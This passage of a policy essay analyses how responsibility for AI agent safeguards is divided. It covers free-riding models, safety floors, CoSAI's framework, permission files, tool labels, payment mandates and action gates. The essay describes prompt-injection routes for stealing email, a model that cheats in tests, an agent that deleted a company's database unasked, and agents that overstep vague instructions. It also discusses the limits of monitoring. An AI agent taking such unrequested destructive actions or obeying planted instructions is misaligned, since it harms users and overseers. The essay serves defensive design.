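| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | Companies search for web pages that carry hidden instructions for agents, and pool what they find | The party with the most to gain for each unit of cost |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Several companies store copies of the same access token | The party with the least to gain for each unit of cost |
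| Best shot | The largest effort | Several companies could each keep a backup of the same database | The party with the most to gain for each unit of cost |

In the total-effort case, Varian finds that one party does all the work and the rest free-ride. That party does too little, because it ignores the benefit to everyone else. It also may not be the party that can do the work at the lowest cost. Suppose protection is worth 10 to a customer, who pays 2 for each unit of effort, and 3 to a platform, which pays 1. The customer gains 5 for each unit of cost and the platform gains 3, so the customer does the work, even though each unit of effort costs it twice what the platform would pay.

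The best-shot case has the same free-riding problem, but one good effort is enough. PocketOS needed only one surviving copy of its data, which Railway had.

In a weakest-link system, extra care is wasted unless everyone else matches it. If three companies hold the same token and one leaves it in a public file, the other two companies' precautions achieve nothing. Many levels of effort are therefore stable, including none. Varian also shows that when care is more burdensome for some parties than for others, adding parties tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care burdensome. This is a good reason to give a token to as few companies as possible.

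If one party acts first and the others can see what it did, total effort stays the same or falls, because the first party can leave the work to the others. But in the weakest-link case, acting in turn helps, because the first party can make the effort knowing that the next will match it, up to the level that is worthwhile for both.

### A precaution that nobody buys

Suppose a backup costs 30 and would avert a loss of 100 shared equally by four parties, any of whom could buy it. Buying one would leave the group 70 better off. But a party that bought it alone would pay 30 to save itself 25, and if another party had already bought one, a second would gain nothing. Each party therefore does better by not buying, whatever the others do, and the group bears a loss of 100 that it could have prevented for 30.

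If they could agree to split the bill, each would pay 7.50 and come out 17.50 ahead. Without a binding agreement, each would still prefer the others to pay.

Even if the price fell to 20, the backup might go unbought. A party that was sure nobody else would buy it would do so and gain 5. But it would gain 25 if another party bought the backup, so all four might wait.

The problem is worse when the loss falls on outsiders. If outsiders bear 80 of the 100, the four parties together stand to lose only 20. Even if they cooperated perfectly, they would save money by letting the accident happen.

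Now suppose that preventing the loss takes two precautions, each costing 30, and that each of two parties controls one. If the loss occurs, each party bears 50 of it. The table shows one party's cost for each combination of their choices.

| | The other party acts | The other party does not act |
|---|---|---|
| This party acts | 30 | 80 |
| This party does not act | 50 | 50 |

If the other party acts, a party loses 30 by acting and 50 by doing nothing. If the other party does nothing, acting adds 30 to the loss of 50. Both acting and neither acting are therefore stable, because neither party would gain by changing its decision alone. Both would prefer that both act, since their combined loss would then be 60 instead of 100.

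If p is the chance that the other party acts, acting costs a party 30 + 50 × (1 − p) on average, while not acting costs it 50. Acting is therefore cheaper only when p is above 0.6. If there are three parties with the same costs and losses, and all three must take precautions to prevent the loss, acting is cheaper only when the chance that both of the others act is above 0.6. If those two decide independently and are equally likely to act, each must be more than about 77% likely to do so.

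The two examples need different remedies. With the single backup, somebody has to change who pays, because it doesn't help for one party to tell the others "I won't buy it" or to promise to buy it when it has every reason to break that promise. With two necessary precautions, no payment is needed, because a believable statement from one party that it has acted is enough to make the other act.

### When a rule for one party lowers safety

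A regulator could try to prevent free riding by requiring a minimum level of safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that such a requirement can reduce safety if it applies to only one company in the chain.

Their model has a "generalist", which makes a general-purpose AI system, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular use. These correspond roughly to a model provider and a developer. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for either company or both. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the generalist chooses how safe to make the technology, and the specialist can make it safer. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

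In the simplest version safety is a single number, and safer products earn more. Let g be the level the generalist reaches, f the final level and s the generalist's share of revenue. With the other quantities set to 1, the payoffs are:

- Generalist: s × f − g²
- Specialist: (1 − s) × f − (f − g)²

The squared terms are the costs of making the technology safer, which rise more and more steeply.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the generalist reaches 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the final level is 0.50. Each company's payoff is 0.1875.

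Now the regulator requires the specialist alone to bring the product's safety up to 0.49, slightly below its previous level of 0.50. The generalist can then invest nothing, because the specialist still has to meet the requirement and makes just enough profit to stay in business. The generalist's payoff rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and safety drops to 0.49. In the paper's worked example, the companies also bargain over how to split the revenue, and safety falls by the same amount.

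The fall can be larger. With an equal split, the payoffs above imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, so a floor of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the generalist earns more by continuing to invest.

Without the floor, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the generalist does, so any cut by the generalist makes the product less safe and reduces the generalist's own revenue. The floor removes that penalty by obliging the specialist to make up the difference. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple version, some floor below the unregulated level backfires however the companies share the revenue. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way.

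Floors on both companies can do much better. When the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would have liked this outcome without regulation, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Once the generalist has done its part, the specialist earns more by doing less than it promised. The rule assures each company that the other will do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

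The result is a warning about how to design rules, not evidence that any existing law has backfired. It depends on customers paying more for safety. If they didn't, neither company in the simple version would invest in safety without regulation, so a weak floor would have no voluntary effort to displace. The model also assumes that companies obey the floor, and it leaves out harm to outsiders, which is often the reason for regulating.

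### One accountable party for each component

To reduce confusion over who is responsible, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, proposes that each component of an AI system should have "exactly one accountable party" (*AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, May 2026). CoSAI's summary of the framework (2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Cisco and IBM among the contributors.

The approach comes from cloud computing, where providers and customers have long divided security work according to what the customer rents. A customer that rents bare infrastructure secures the software it installs, while the provider looks after the buildings, machines and network. A customer that rents a finished application leaves nearly all the technical work to the provider, but still decides who may use the application and what data goes into it. Platforms for building applications fall in between.

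CoSAI extends earlier three-layer versions of this model, including Microsoft's, to five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Responsibility for a component can depend on the type of service. For example, a customer that builds an agent on a rented platform is accountable for the agent's standing instructions, but if the customer uses a finished product, the application's developer is accountable for them.

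CoSAI illustrates the division with a prompt injection attack that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems apart, which limits the damage. The application developer is accountable for checking inputs and controlling what data the chatbot can reach. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot could see and planning for incidents.

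This helps with the problem of many hands, since investigators know in advance whom to ask about each failed control. It helps less with free riding. In the backup example, if one of the four parties were named as accountable, it would still pay 30 to save 25. It would buy the backup only if going without it cost more than 5 extra, through a penalty, a lost contract or damage to its reputation. CoSAI acknowledges that the framework sets no consequences and leaves these to law, contracts and companies' own policies.

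The analogy with the cloud is also weaker for agents. A cloud provider and its customer can divide the work in their contract. But an agent's actions may affect a shop or an airline that has no contract with the model provider or the developer, and CoSAI's main tables of responsibilities have no column for such a business.

### The cheapest preventer and the last in the chain

Another approach changes the incentives directly, which a name in a table does not, by making the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply pay for the harm if it occurs. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider, an idea closely associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In the backup example, say one of the four parties can buy the backup for 30, while it would cost any of the others 60. If the law makes the first party bear the whole loss of 100, it will buy the backup, and the others won't need to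 do anything.

Varian points out that the rule is correct only in special cases, such as total effort. It fails when preventing an accident requires precautions from both parties. If one party must bear its own loss of 50 and compensate the other for its loss of 50, the other loses nothing from an accident and will not spend 30 on its precaution. The first party's precaution is useless alone, so the accident still happens.

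Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a party that falls short must pay for the other's loss. In the example, a party that skips its precaution while the other acts would pay 100 instead of 30. If the other party skips its precaution, a party that acts pays 30 and is compensated for its loss, while one that also skips would bear 50. Acting is now cheaper whatever the other party does. The rule works only if the court can tell what reasonable care is and the careless party can afford to pay.

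Identifying the least-cost avoider can also be difficult. Railway was a strong candidate in the PocketOS case. But for prompt injection, the cheapest remedy may be better training, a narrower set of tools or a confirmation step, and different companies control these. The least-cost avoider may also change with the next model.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the premise that an independent agent, human or artificial, can make promises only about its own behaviour. Whoever receives an offer, an answer or a command can decline it, and so is responsible for accepting it. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle. Under this principle, the model is responsible for how it responds to a request, the agent software for acting on the response, and each tool for granting access. The agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility"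 for the agent, and the end user has "final responsibility" for choosing to use the whole arrangement.

This approach has the advantage that somebody must always answer, even when the cause is unclear. It also explains why a platform can't simply blame the agent for a command that the platform chose to carry out. But the power to refuse is little use to someone who can't recognise the danger, and users often know the least about how an agent works. When the user does not own the agent, "ultimate" and "final" responsibility also belong to different parties, who can still dispute which of them is responsible, though the principle was supposed to settle this. Burgess concedes that in a system of many agents, the chain may have no single end.

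A rule that always made the last party liable could also encourage earlier parties to do less. Something similar happened in the model by Laufer and colleagues, where safety fell because the law obliged the specialist to make up for whatever the generalist left undone. Burgess does keep earlier parties responsible for serious bugs and negligence, and the principle would need those exceptions to be strong.

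### One owner for each safeguard, several safeguards for each harm

CoSAI wants one accountable party per component "to prevent overlaps". But overlap protects people when safeguards are unreliable, so this rule seems to exclude the backup protection that agents need.

The conflict mostly disappears if each safeguard counts as a separate component. A developer can own the approval screen and a platform can own the delay before a deletion takes effect, although both guard against the same accident. Similarly, in CoSAI's prompt injection example, four parties own different defences against one attack. The rule still forbids two owners for the same approval screen, each of whom might assume the other had tested it.

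Clear ownership can make overlap work better. Cheng (2005) argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable when people free-ride on one another. Suppose one careful checker misses 10 dangerous actions in 100. Two equally careful checkers working independently would together miss 1 in 100. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 40 in 100, together they miss 16 in 100. The pair does worse than the single careful checker whenever each misses more than about 32 in 100.

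To keep a shared duty from going undone, each party has to answer for its own safeguard even when another safeguard prevents the harm. If a payment provider lets through a charge above the agreed ceiling and the shop happens to cancel the order, the provider has still failed. If it were held responsible only when someone was harmed, it could rely on luck or on the shop's care.

CoSAI does not always follow its own rule. It lists two accountable parties for three of its five layers, which is easy to reconcile with the rule because each of those layers contains several components that could have different owners. Its treatment of the most autonomous agents, which people supervise least, is harder to reconcile. CoSAI says the company that supplies the agent platform shares accountability for these agents' behaviour with the application developer.

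The rule also leaves nobody in charge of how the safeguards combine. Singhal observes in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) that a flaw in a model reaches every copy at once. A developer's agent and a platform's fraud check that run on the same model can therefore fail together, and neither company would discover this by inspecting only its own part.

Thompson's remedy for many hands addresses this kind of problem by giving named people the duty to examine how an organisation's parts fit together and to correct faults in the design. He says these people should be independent of those they oversee and also know the organisation well, and he admits that these requirements are in tension. CoSAI gives a similar job to the governance staff of the organisation that uses the AI system. A bank may have such staff and enough bargaining power to ask its suppliers which models they rely on. A company the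 size of PocketOS probably has neither, so a platform, an insurer or a regulator that deals with many such companies would be better placed to find the weaknesses they share.

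## Declaring a limit: what each party would state

Giving each safeguard one owner helps the other parties only if they know what that safeguard covers. For example, a payment provider that knows a developer has capped its agent's orders at $200 can treat a $900 order as a fault instead of an ordinary charge. A believable statement from one company can also be enough to make another act, as in the earlier example of two companies that both had to take a precaution.

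### Five kinds of statement

People use the word "permission" for several different things. Suppose a dental practice has an agent that orders its supplies. The parties might make five kinds of statement about it:

- What the agent can do: search a supplier's catalogue and submit an order.
- What it may do: submit up to five orders an hour, under the supplier's rules for agents.
- What it must not do: order prescription-only medicines without a prescriber.
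- What a given call will cause: submitting an order charges the card, and repeating the call places a second order.
- What the user has authorised: gloves and masks, this week, for no more than $200.

Any of these can be true without the others. The agent may be technically able to do things nobody authorised, and a user may authorise an order that the supplier forbids.

The PocketOS deletion shows what can happen when software treats the ability to do something as permission to do it. Jer Crane had meant the token only for managing web domains, but Railway's system accepted it for every action the token technically allowed. Crane had not recorded the token's purpose anywhere that Railway's software could check.

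A missing prohibition can also be mistaken for permission. No list of bans can cover everything. The PocketOS agent's ban on destructive git commands, for example, did not cover deleting a storage volume. *The Agent Action Control Manifest* (Schrock, 2026), a draft format for online services, forbids software from concluding that an action is safe because a service's list omits it.

A tool's effects are also easy to confuse with permission to use it. An agent's software might run a read-only tool without asking anyone, because the tool changes nothing. But the dental practice may have no right to let the agent read a patient's file, and the harm could be serious if another tool can then email the contents to a stranger.

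### What model providers publish

Model providers already publish three kinds of document that bear on agents' limits. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how the company wants its models to behave, including whom they should follow when instructions conflict. A usage policy lists what customers must not do with the models, such as commit fraud. A system card reports what the company found when it tested a model.

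A behaviour specification describes the model that a company is trying to make, rather than the finished product. Test results show how close the company has come. A provider can aim for an honest model and still find, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, that the model sometimes cheats even when told not to.

These documents are also prose written for people. A supplier's checkout system can't look up a system card before it accepts an order, and the card usually wouldn't cover tools that a developer has since connected to the model.

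### What developers would state, and what they disclose now

The developer chooses the tools, so it is the natural party to list what an agent can do. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes that developers or deployers submit three things to a regulator: the agent's action space, which is the set of actions it may take without a person; an autonomy limit, which is the longest run of actions before a person has to step in, with an explanation of how they count it; and evidence that shorter runs are safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. The proposal comes from one IBM researcher's position paper and is not in force.

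Osogami is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. He assumes that developers can leave obviously dangerous actions out of the action space, so that each remaining action is harmless by itself in normal circumstances. A long sequence of these actions might still lead to a dangerous situation, and nobody can list every such situation in advance. Osogami therefore limits the length of the sequence. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, an agent may take T actions in a row. The count could include only actions with effects outside the agent, such as calls to other services, and exclude the words the model generates.

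A limit that covers "all sequences" of actions is hard to verify. An agent with 20 possible actions has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of ten, even before counting the different inputs each action can take. Any evidence that the limit holds would therefore come from a sample, which can miss rare failures.

Length is also a poor guide to accidents like the one at PocketOS, where a single command did the damage and the action space would have mattered more. A developer that had to write down "delete a production database" might have reconsidered. But a coding agent that can run any command doesn't need a separate entry for deletion, since "run commands" covers it. Osogami says an agent is not fit for deployment if its action space is too open for anyone to ensure that each action is safe. Applied strictly, that rule would probably exclude most of today's general coding agents,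 which many people would consider too restrictive.

Developers disclose far less than such a submission would contain. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, with 45 fields for each. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 on safety. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no testing by outsiders for 23.

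Only four products had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy in the Index, these four were the only ones with any published safety evaluation of the agent. Leon Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that developers' general safety frameworks "sound reassuring" but come with limited evidence.

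Developers were more forthcoming about how to stop an agent. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four agents that ran autonomously. Two of the five browser agents gave users no easy way to intervene after a task began. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents mostly offered optional guardrails, so someone dealing with one of those agents would have to ask the business, not the platform, what limits apply.

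An empty field does not prove that a safeguard is missing. The researchers read documentation and tried demonstrations, but did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but fewer than a quarter replied and only four made substantive comments. The survey is almost a year old, but it is good evidence of what an outsider could find out at the end of 2025, which is what matters to a shop or user who has to rely on public statements.

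### Permission files and labels on tools

Website owners have been able to declare limits to software since 1994. They can use a robots.txt file to list the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) should leave alone, and to request a delay between visits. The file was designed for programs that read pages, so a shop cannot use it to say that agents may fill a basket but must not check out.

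*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites state what AI agents may do in a file called agent-permissions.json. Each rule names an action such as clicking, the part of the page it applies to, and whether the site allows it. Rules can also include conditions. One sample rule lets agents click a "post" button up to ten times an hour, and another requires a person's confirmation before an agent follows a link. Rules that aren't tied to a part of the page go in a separate list in plain language, such as a request that agents add "_bot" to the username of any account they create. A site can also point agents to an interface made for software, which is usually more reliable than clicking through pages.

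An agent's browser can check a rule about a button before the click reaches the site, but a sentence about good conduct has to be interpreted by the model. A hostile site could use such sentences for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat them as untrusted text. They have built a software library for reading the files and a tool for generating them, but the format is still a proposal.

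*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a rival, an agents.txt file with separate rules for personal agents, paying subscribers' agents, crawlers that collect training data and malicious bots. The paper presents this as more than an honour system, because the server would apply the rule that matches each visitor's identification. That works only when the identification is true, and nobody who runs a malicious bot will identify it as one.

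Labels on tools are further along. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools, which 20 of the 30 agents in the Index support. Since March 2025 whoever supplies a tool has been able to attach four optional labels, each with a default:

| Question about the tool | Assumption if there is no label |
|---|---|
| Does it only read, without changing anything? | No |
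| If it makes changes, could they be destructive? | Yes |
| Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| Does it deal with systems or content outside a closed setting? | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, so software that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. But according to the Model Context Protocol (2026), many tools come without labels, and agents' software varies in how strictly it applies the defaults. Software most often uses the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

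Accurate labels on individual tools can still miss a danger that comes from combining them. If an agent can read private email, open untrusted web pages and send messages, an attacker can steal the email by planting an instruction on a page that makes the agent send it out. None of the three tools is especially risky alone. By March 2026 developers had made five proposals for further labels or related features, several of them meant to help software detect such combinations, but none had become part of the protocol.

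Schrock's draft would have a service state much more about each serious action, including whether anyone can undo it, roughly how much it might cost, which other systems it affects and whether a person must consent. It would also name the details that an approval has to match, so that an approval to pay $250,000 to one vendor could not be used to pay $300,000 to another. The document is an individual's Internet-Draft, a working paper with no official standing, and expires on 3 January 2027.

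### Lists from regulators

Regulators can list what is forbidden or what they have approved. The EU AI Act bans a set of practices, including social scoring, and the US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. These lists cover practices and products rather than individual actions, so an agent's software could not use either to check whether it may send a particular prescription to a pharmacy.

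*The Registry Vision* proposes that regulators certify standard versions of high-stakes actions, such as giving medical advice, and that agents be required to use those versions. Its author, an individual, calls the scheme hypothetical, and no regulator has adopted it.

The choice between the two sorts of list matters most for new actions. If a regulator lists only forbidden actions, an agent may take a new action until the regulator bans it, but if agents may take only certified actions, a new one has to wait for approval, however useful or harmless it is.

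### The user's mandate

A mandate is a user's recorded grant of authority to an agent, with its scope, ceiling and expiry. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google created, includes a format for mandates. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, describes two stages. An "open" mandate records the user's goals, budget and acceptable ways to pay before the agent has chosen what to buy. Once the checkout is final, the mandate becomes "closed" and authorises one amount for that checkout.

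The open stage lets an agent shop while the user is away. According to the FIDO Alliance, version 0.2 of the protocol added these purchases, which follow instructions the user approved beforehand. Google has since handed the protocol to the Alliance. A working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa is still developing the industry standard, drawing on the protocol and on Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard contributed.

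The Agentic Commerce Protocol's allowance is a simpler mandate, with no field for the goods. It is enough when the buyer has just approved the basket on a screen, but an agent shopping alone needs a mandate that covers what to buy as well as how much it can spend.

### Ordering supplies for up to $200

Here is a full set of declarations for the dental practice's agent. The wording is illustrative, and the last column gives the status of each format in December 2026.

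| Party | What it would state | Kind of statement | Format and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model should ask if an instruction about money is unclear | May do | Behaviour specification, in use |
| Model provider | Customers must not use the model for fraud | Must not do | Usage policy, in use |
| Model provider | How often the model exceeded a budget in tests | Can do | System card, in use, though few cover whole agents |
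| Developer | The agent can search, fill a basket and order, but cannot add a card or change the delivery address. It stops after 30 actions | Can do | Osogami's submission to a regulator, a proposal |
| Supplier (platform) | Agents may submit up to five orders an hour | May do | agent-permissions.json, a proposal |
| Supplier (platform) | Ordering makes a change, reaches outside systems and is not safe to repeat | Will cause | MCP labels, in use |
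| Supplier (platform) | Ordering costs money and is hard to reverse after dispatch | Will cause | Schrock's manifest, a draft |
| Regulator | No prescription-only medicines without a prescriber | Must not do | Law in prose, in use. Certified actions are only a proposal |
| User | The mandate below | Has authorised | Agent Payments Protocol, published, with an industry standard in development |

The practice manager's mandate might read: "Buy medium nitrile gloves and surgical masks from this supplier, for delivery to the practice. All orders together must cost no more than $200, including tax and delivery. Do not buy substitutes or subscriptions. This authority ends at 6 p.m. on Friday. Ask me about anything else."

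This is much longer than "order supplies, up to $200", but each addition prevents a misunderstanding. Suppose the agent submits an order for $180, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent tries again. If the $200 limit applies to each order, both orders comply and the practice pays $360. A $200 limit on all orders together rules out the second one. The supplier's label also helps, because it signals that the agent's software should check what happened to the first order before repeating the call.

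Delivery charges cause a smaller problem. Goods costing $195 with $15 for delivery come to $210, which is over the limit only if the limit includes delivery. Subscriptions cause a larger problem, because a first monthly payment of $190 is within the limit but a year of payments comes to $2,280.

The supplier's limit does not protect the practice's budget. Five orders an hour at $200 each would come to $1,000 an hour, and the supplier might have no objection. An order stays within every declared limit only if the agent can place it, the supplier accepts it, the law allows it and the manager has authorised it.

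### False labels

A declaration may be wrong. The supplier of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool can label it read-only even though it deletes files, and has some reason to, since fewer confirmation prompts make a tool more pleasant to use. The protocol therefore requires agents' software to distrust labels unless it trusts the supplier. The protocol's developers concede that most software doesn't make this distinction and treats the user's decision to install a tool as sufficient proof of trust.

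Honest statements can also turn out false. Cursor promised guardrails against destructive commands in its documentation, but they did not stop the PocketOS deletion. A developer's accurate label can become wrong when somebody updates the tool.

Statements about identity have the same weakness. The Index found that six of its 30 agents presented themselves to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. A permission file can't separate agents from human visitors if the two look alike. Of the 30, only ChatGPT Agent attached a cryptographic signature to its requests, which a website can check against a published key.

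### Vague instructions

A sincere instruction can still leave an agent guessing. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how coding agents respond when this happens. They prepared 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of the request for each, making 2,208 requests in total. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they identified the object (four levels) and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems (two levels). The environment and the correct action stayed the same across all versions of a job, so only the wording could explain a change in behaviour.

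The researchers ran five pairings of a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek-v4) with agent software (Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode). They turned off the prompts that ask a person for approval. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state and recorded whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the job required.

Agents overstepped in one of these ways in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the pairing. In many of the other runs, they took no action. Among the runs in which they acted, they overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8%. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of all runs, which overstates how often agents overstepped.

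Identifying the object mattered far more than anything else in the request. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did exactly the right thing, counting only runs in which it acted:

| What varied in the request | Clearest or safest version | Vaguest or riskiest version |
|---|---|---|
| The object | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| The action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| How far a mistake would spread | 42.4% | 43.0% |

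The last row is the most worrying. Agents took no more care when a mistake would affect shared systems, and they acted in 64.0% of runs, compared with 65.5% when the damage would stay contained. A sensible employee unsure which database to delete would surely hesitate longer if customers were using one of them.

Agents differed widely in how often they asked a question instead. Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs with one piece of software and 44.5% with another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own software but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI's software gives the model an explicit way to ask. If so, a developer could raise the rate without a better model.

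The numbers do not predict how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The tests used simplified systems with nobody supervising, and many of the requests were deliberately vague. Only one action counted as correct, so a defensible alternative could count as a failure. All three models are also well behind the best models of December 2026. Comparisons between versions of the same job are more informative than the totals because every version ran under the same conditions.

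Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as an example of an underspecified instruction. The example fits only partly, because by Crane's account nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so clearer wording might not have helped. Even when the request in the experiment identified the object exactly, agents went further than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

The result suggests that, for the dental practice, asking for "the usual gloves" is riskier than a loosely worded request to buy a named product. The result comes from software maintenance, so the size of the effect may differ for shopping. Still, payment formats have focused on the amount, and the description of the goods may need at least as much attention.

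### Ignored files

Even a true and precise declaration has no effect on software that never reads it. The best evidence comes from robots.txt, a file websites have used for three decades. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 130 bots that identified themselves, using 40 days of traffic to 36 websites at their university. On one busy site they posted three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each, and compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Crawlers that gather data for search-engine marketing complied most often, followed by AI assistants and AI data collectors, while search engines' own crawlers were among the least compliant. Some kinds of bot, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file.

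The evidence comes from only one site at one university, and the three versions ran one after another, so some of the change could reflect different traffic in different weeks. Some of the bots that appeared to break the rules were also impostors using the names of compliant bots. An earlier and much smaller study, which Kim and colleagues describe, found that six of seven AI bots obeyed the file, as their operators had promised. The exception was Bytespider, whose operator, ByteDance, had made no such promise.

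Commercial figures show the same pattern. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reports a TollBit figure of 30% for the fourth quarter. For the first half of 2026, TollBit reported that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified in Europe had reached pages that sites had told them to avoid. That figure is a share of fetchers, while the earlier ones are shares of requests, so the lower number doesn't mean that compliance improved. TollBit sells bot monitoring and content licensing to publishers, so it benefits if they are worried.

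TollBit counts every request to a page that robots.txt disallows as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) shows that some operators have promised very little. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, because a person asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, and according to Google's documentation, such fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic states that all three of its bots obey robots.txt, including the one that acts on users' requests.

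So part of the apparent disobedience is a disagreement about whether a user's request can substitute for the site's permission. The site owner's file is equally clear whichever side is right, but an owner who wants to keep all of these bots out will have to block them.

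## Enforcing a limit: what each party would build

A website owner who blocks a bot no longer has to hope that the bot reads a file. Blocking is one way to enforce a limit, and others range from removing a tool to fining a company. They differ in when they work and in whether they need the model to cooperate:

| When it works | Only if the model cooperates | Whatever the model does |
|---|---|---|
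| Before the action | Training the model to refuse | Leaving out a tool, or issuing a token that cannot delete |
| During the action | Telling the model to stop if something looks wrong | Cutting off access partway through a task, or holding a deletion for 48 hours |
| After the action | Asking the agent to report its mistakes | Restoring a backup, refunding a payment or fining a company |

The PocketOS agent's three layers of protection all depended on the model complying with them, and they failed together. A control that works without the model's compliance is a good second layer. It can still fail because of a bug or a badly chosen limit, but usually not because of the model's own error.

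Most of these controls are already commercially available. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Major providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them, including all seven enforcement mechanisms, which are access control, output filters, geographic restrictions, rate limits, action permissions, sandboxes and off-switches.

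Ansari rates the availability and effectiveness of enforcement mechanisms separately. The effectiveness ratings cover 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of skill with four roles (developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner). Ansari rates each mechanism as adequate against only two or three of the 12, although some of the 12 don't apply to every mechanism. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measured failure rates.

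### What a system can do and what its rules cover

A control can stop only the actions that reach it. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes every system that acts on the world as having two boundaries, one around everything the system can do with its tools, code and connections, and the other around everything its rules cover. Actions that the system can take but its rules don't cover are a risk. McCann calls rules about things the system cannot do "theater".

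In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks outgoing email for sensitive data, but the browsing tool can also send data out, and nothing checks it. The filter also looks for credit card numbers, which this agent has no way to obtain. Another filter might reduce the risk a little, but it might also be another check that only appears to protect, because different teams usually maintain the tools and the rules.

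McCann argues that training and monitoring cannot close the gap even in principle. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation from 1953, and runs as follows:

1. Take any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has it.
2. Agents can write and run programs in general-purpose languages such as Python.
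3. "Everything this program does complies with the policy" is a property of this kind.
4. So no filter, monitor or trained model can always tell compliant programs from the rest.

McCann's remedy is to check each action the agent requests, which is simpler because it doesn't require predicting what a program will do. The agent's code can run any calculation, but it cannot act directly. To act, it has to submit a structured request, such as "pay this shop $200", to a gate that compares the request with a list of permissions and then carries it out or refuses. If every action has to pass through the gate, the two boundaries coincide.

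McCann provides computer-checked proofs that one such design has this property. In a test of 50 runs on that system, the gate had almost no effect on speed. The median time was 0.23 milliseconds with the gate and 0.24 without it.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs. It does not determine how often an imperfect checker errs, and training might make violations very rare. A checker could avoid approving any bad program by refusing every program it cannot verify, but it would also block many good ones. McCann accepts that layers of imperfect checks can be safe enough for many uses.

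The claim about monitoring depends partly on how "monitor" is defined. McCann concedes that a monitor with the power to block actions "is no longer a monitor" but a boundary, so a fraud check that stops a charge would count as the remedy rather than an example of the problem. Checking one proposed payment against a ceiling is also much easier than predicting everything a program might do.

McCann supports the case against monitoring with a calculation. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, and each action is equally likely to take any route, the chance that at least one of n actions escapes the monitor is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000.

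But most actions that escape a monitor are harmless. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, and that dangerous actions are no more likely than others to escape. The chance that at least one dangerous action escapes in 1,000 actions is then about 0.1%. The chance is higher if an attacker is looking for the gap, or if the gap contains the most dangerous tools. At PocketOS, the route that nobody had restricted could delete the company's data.

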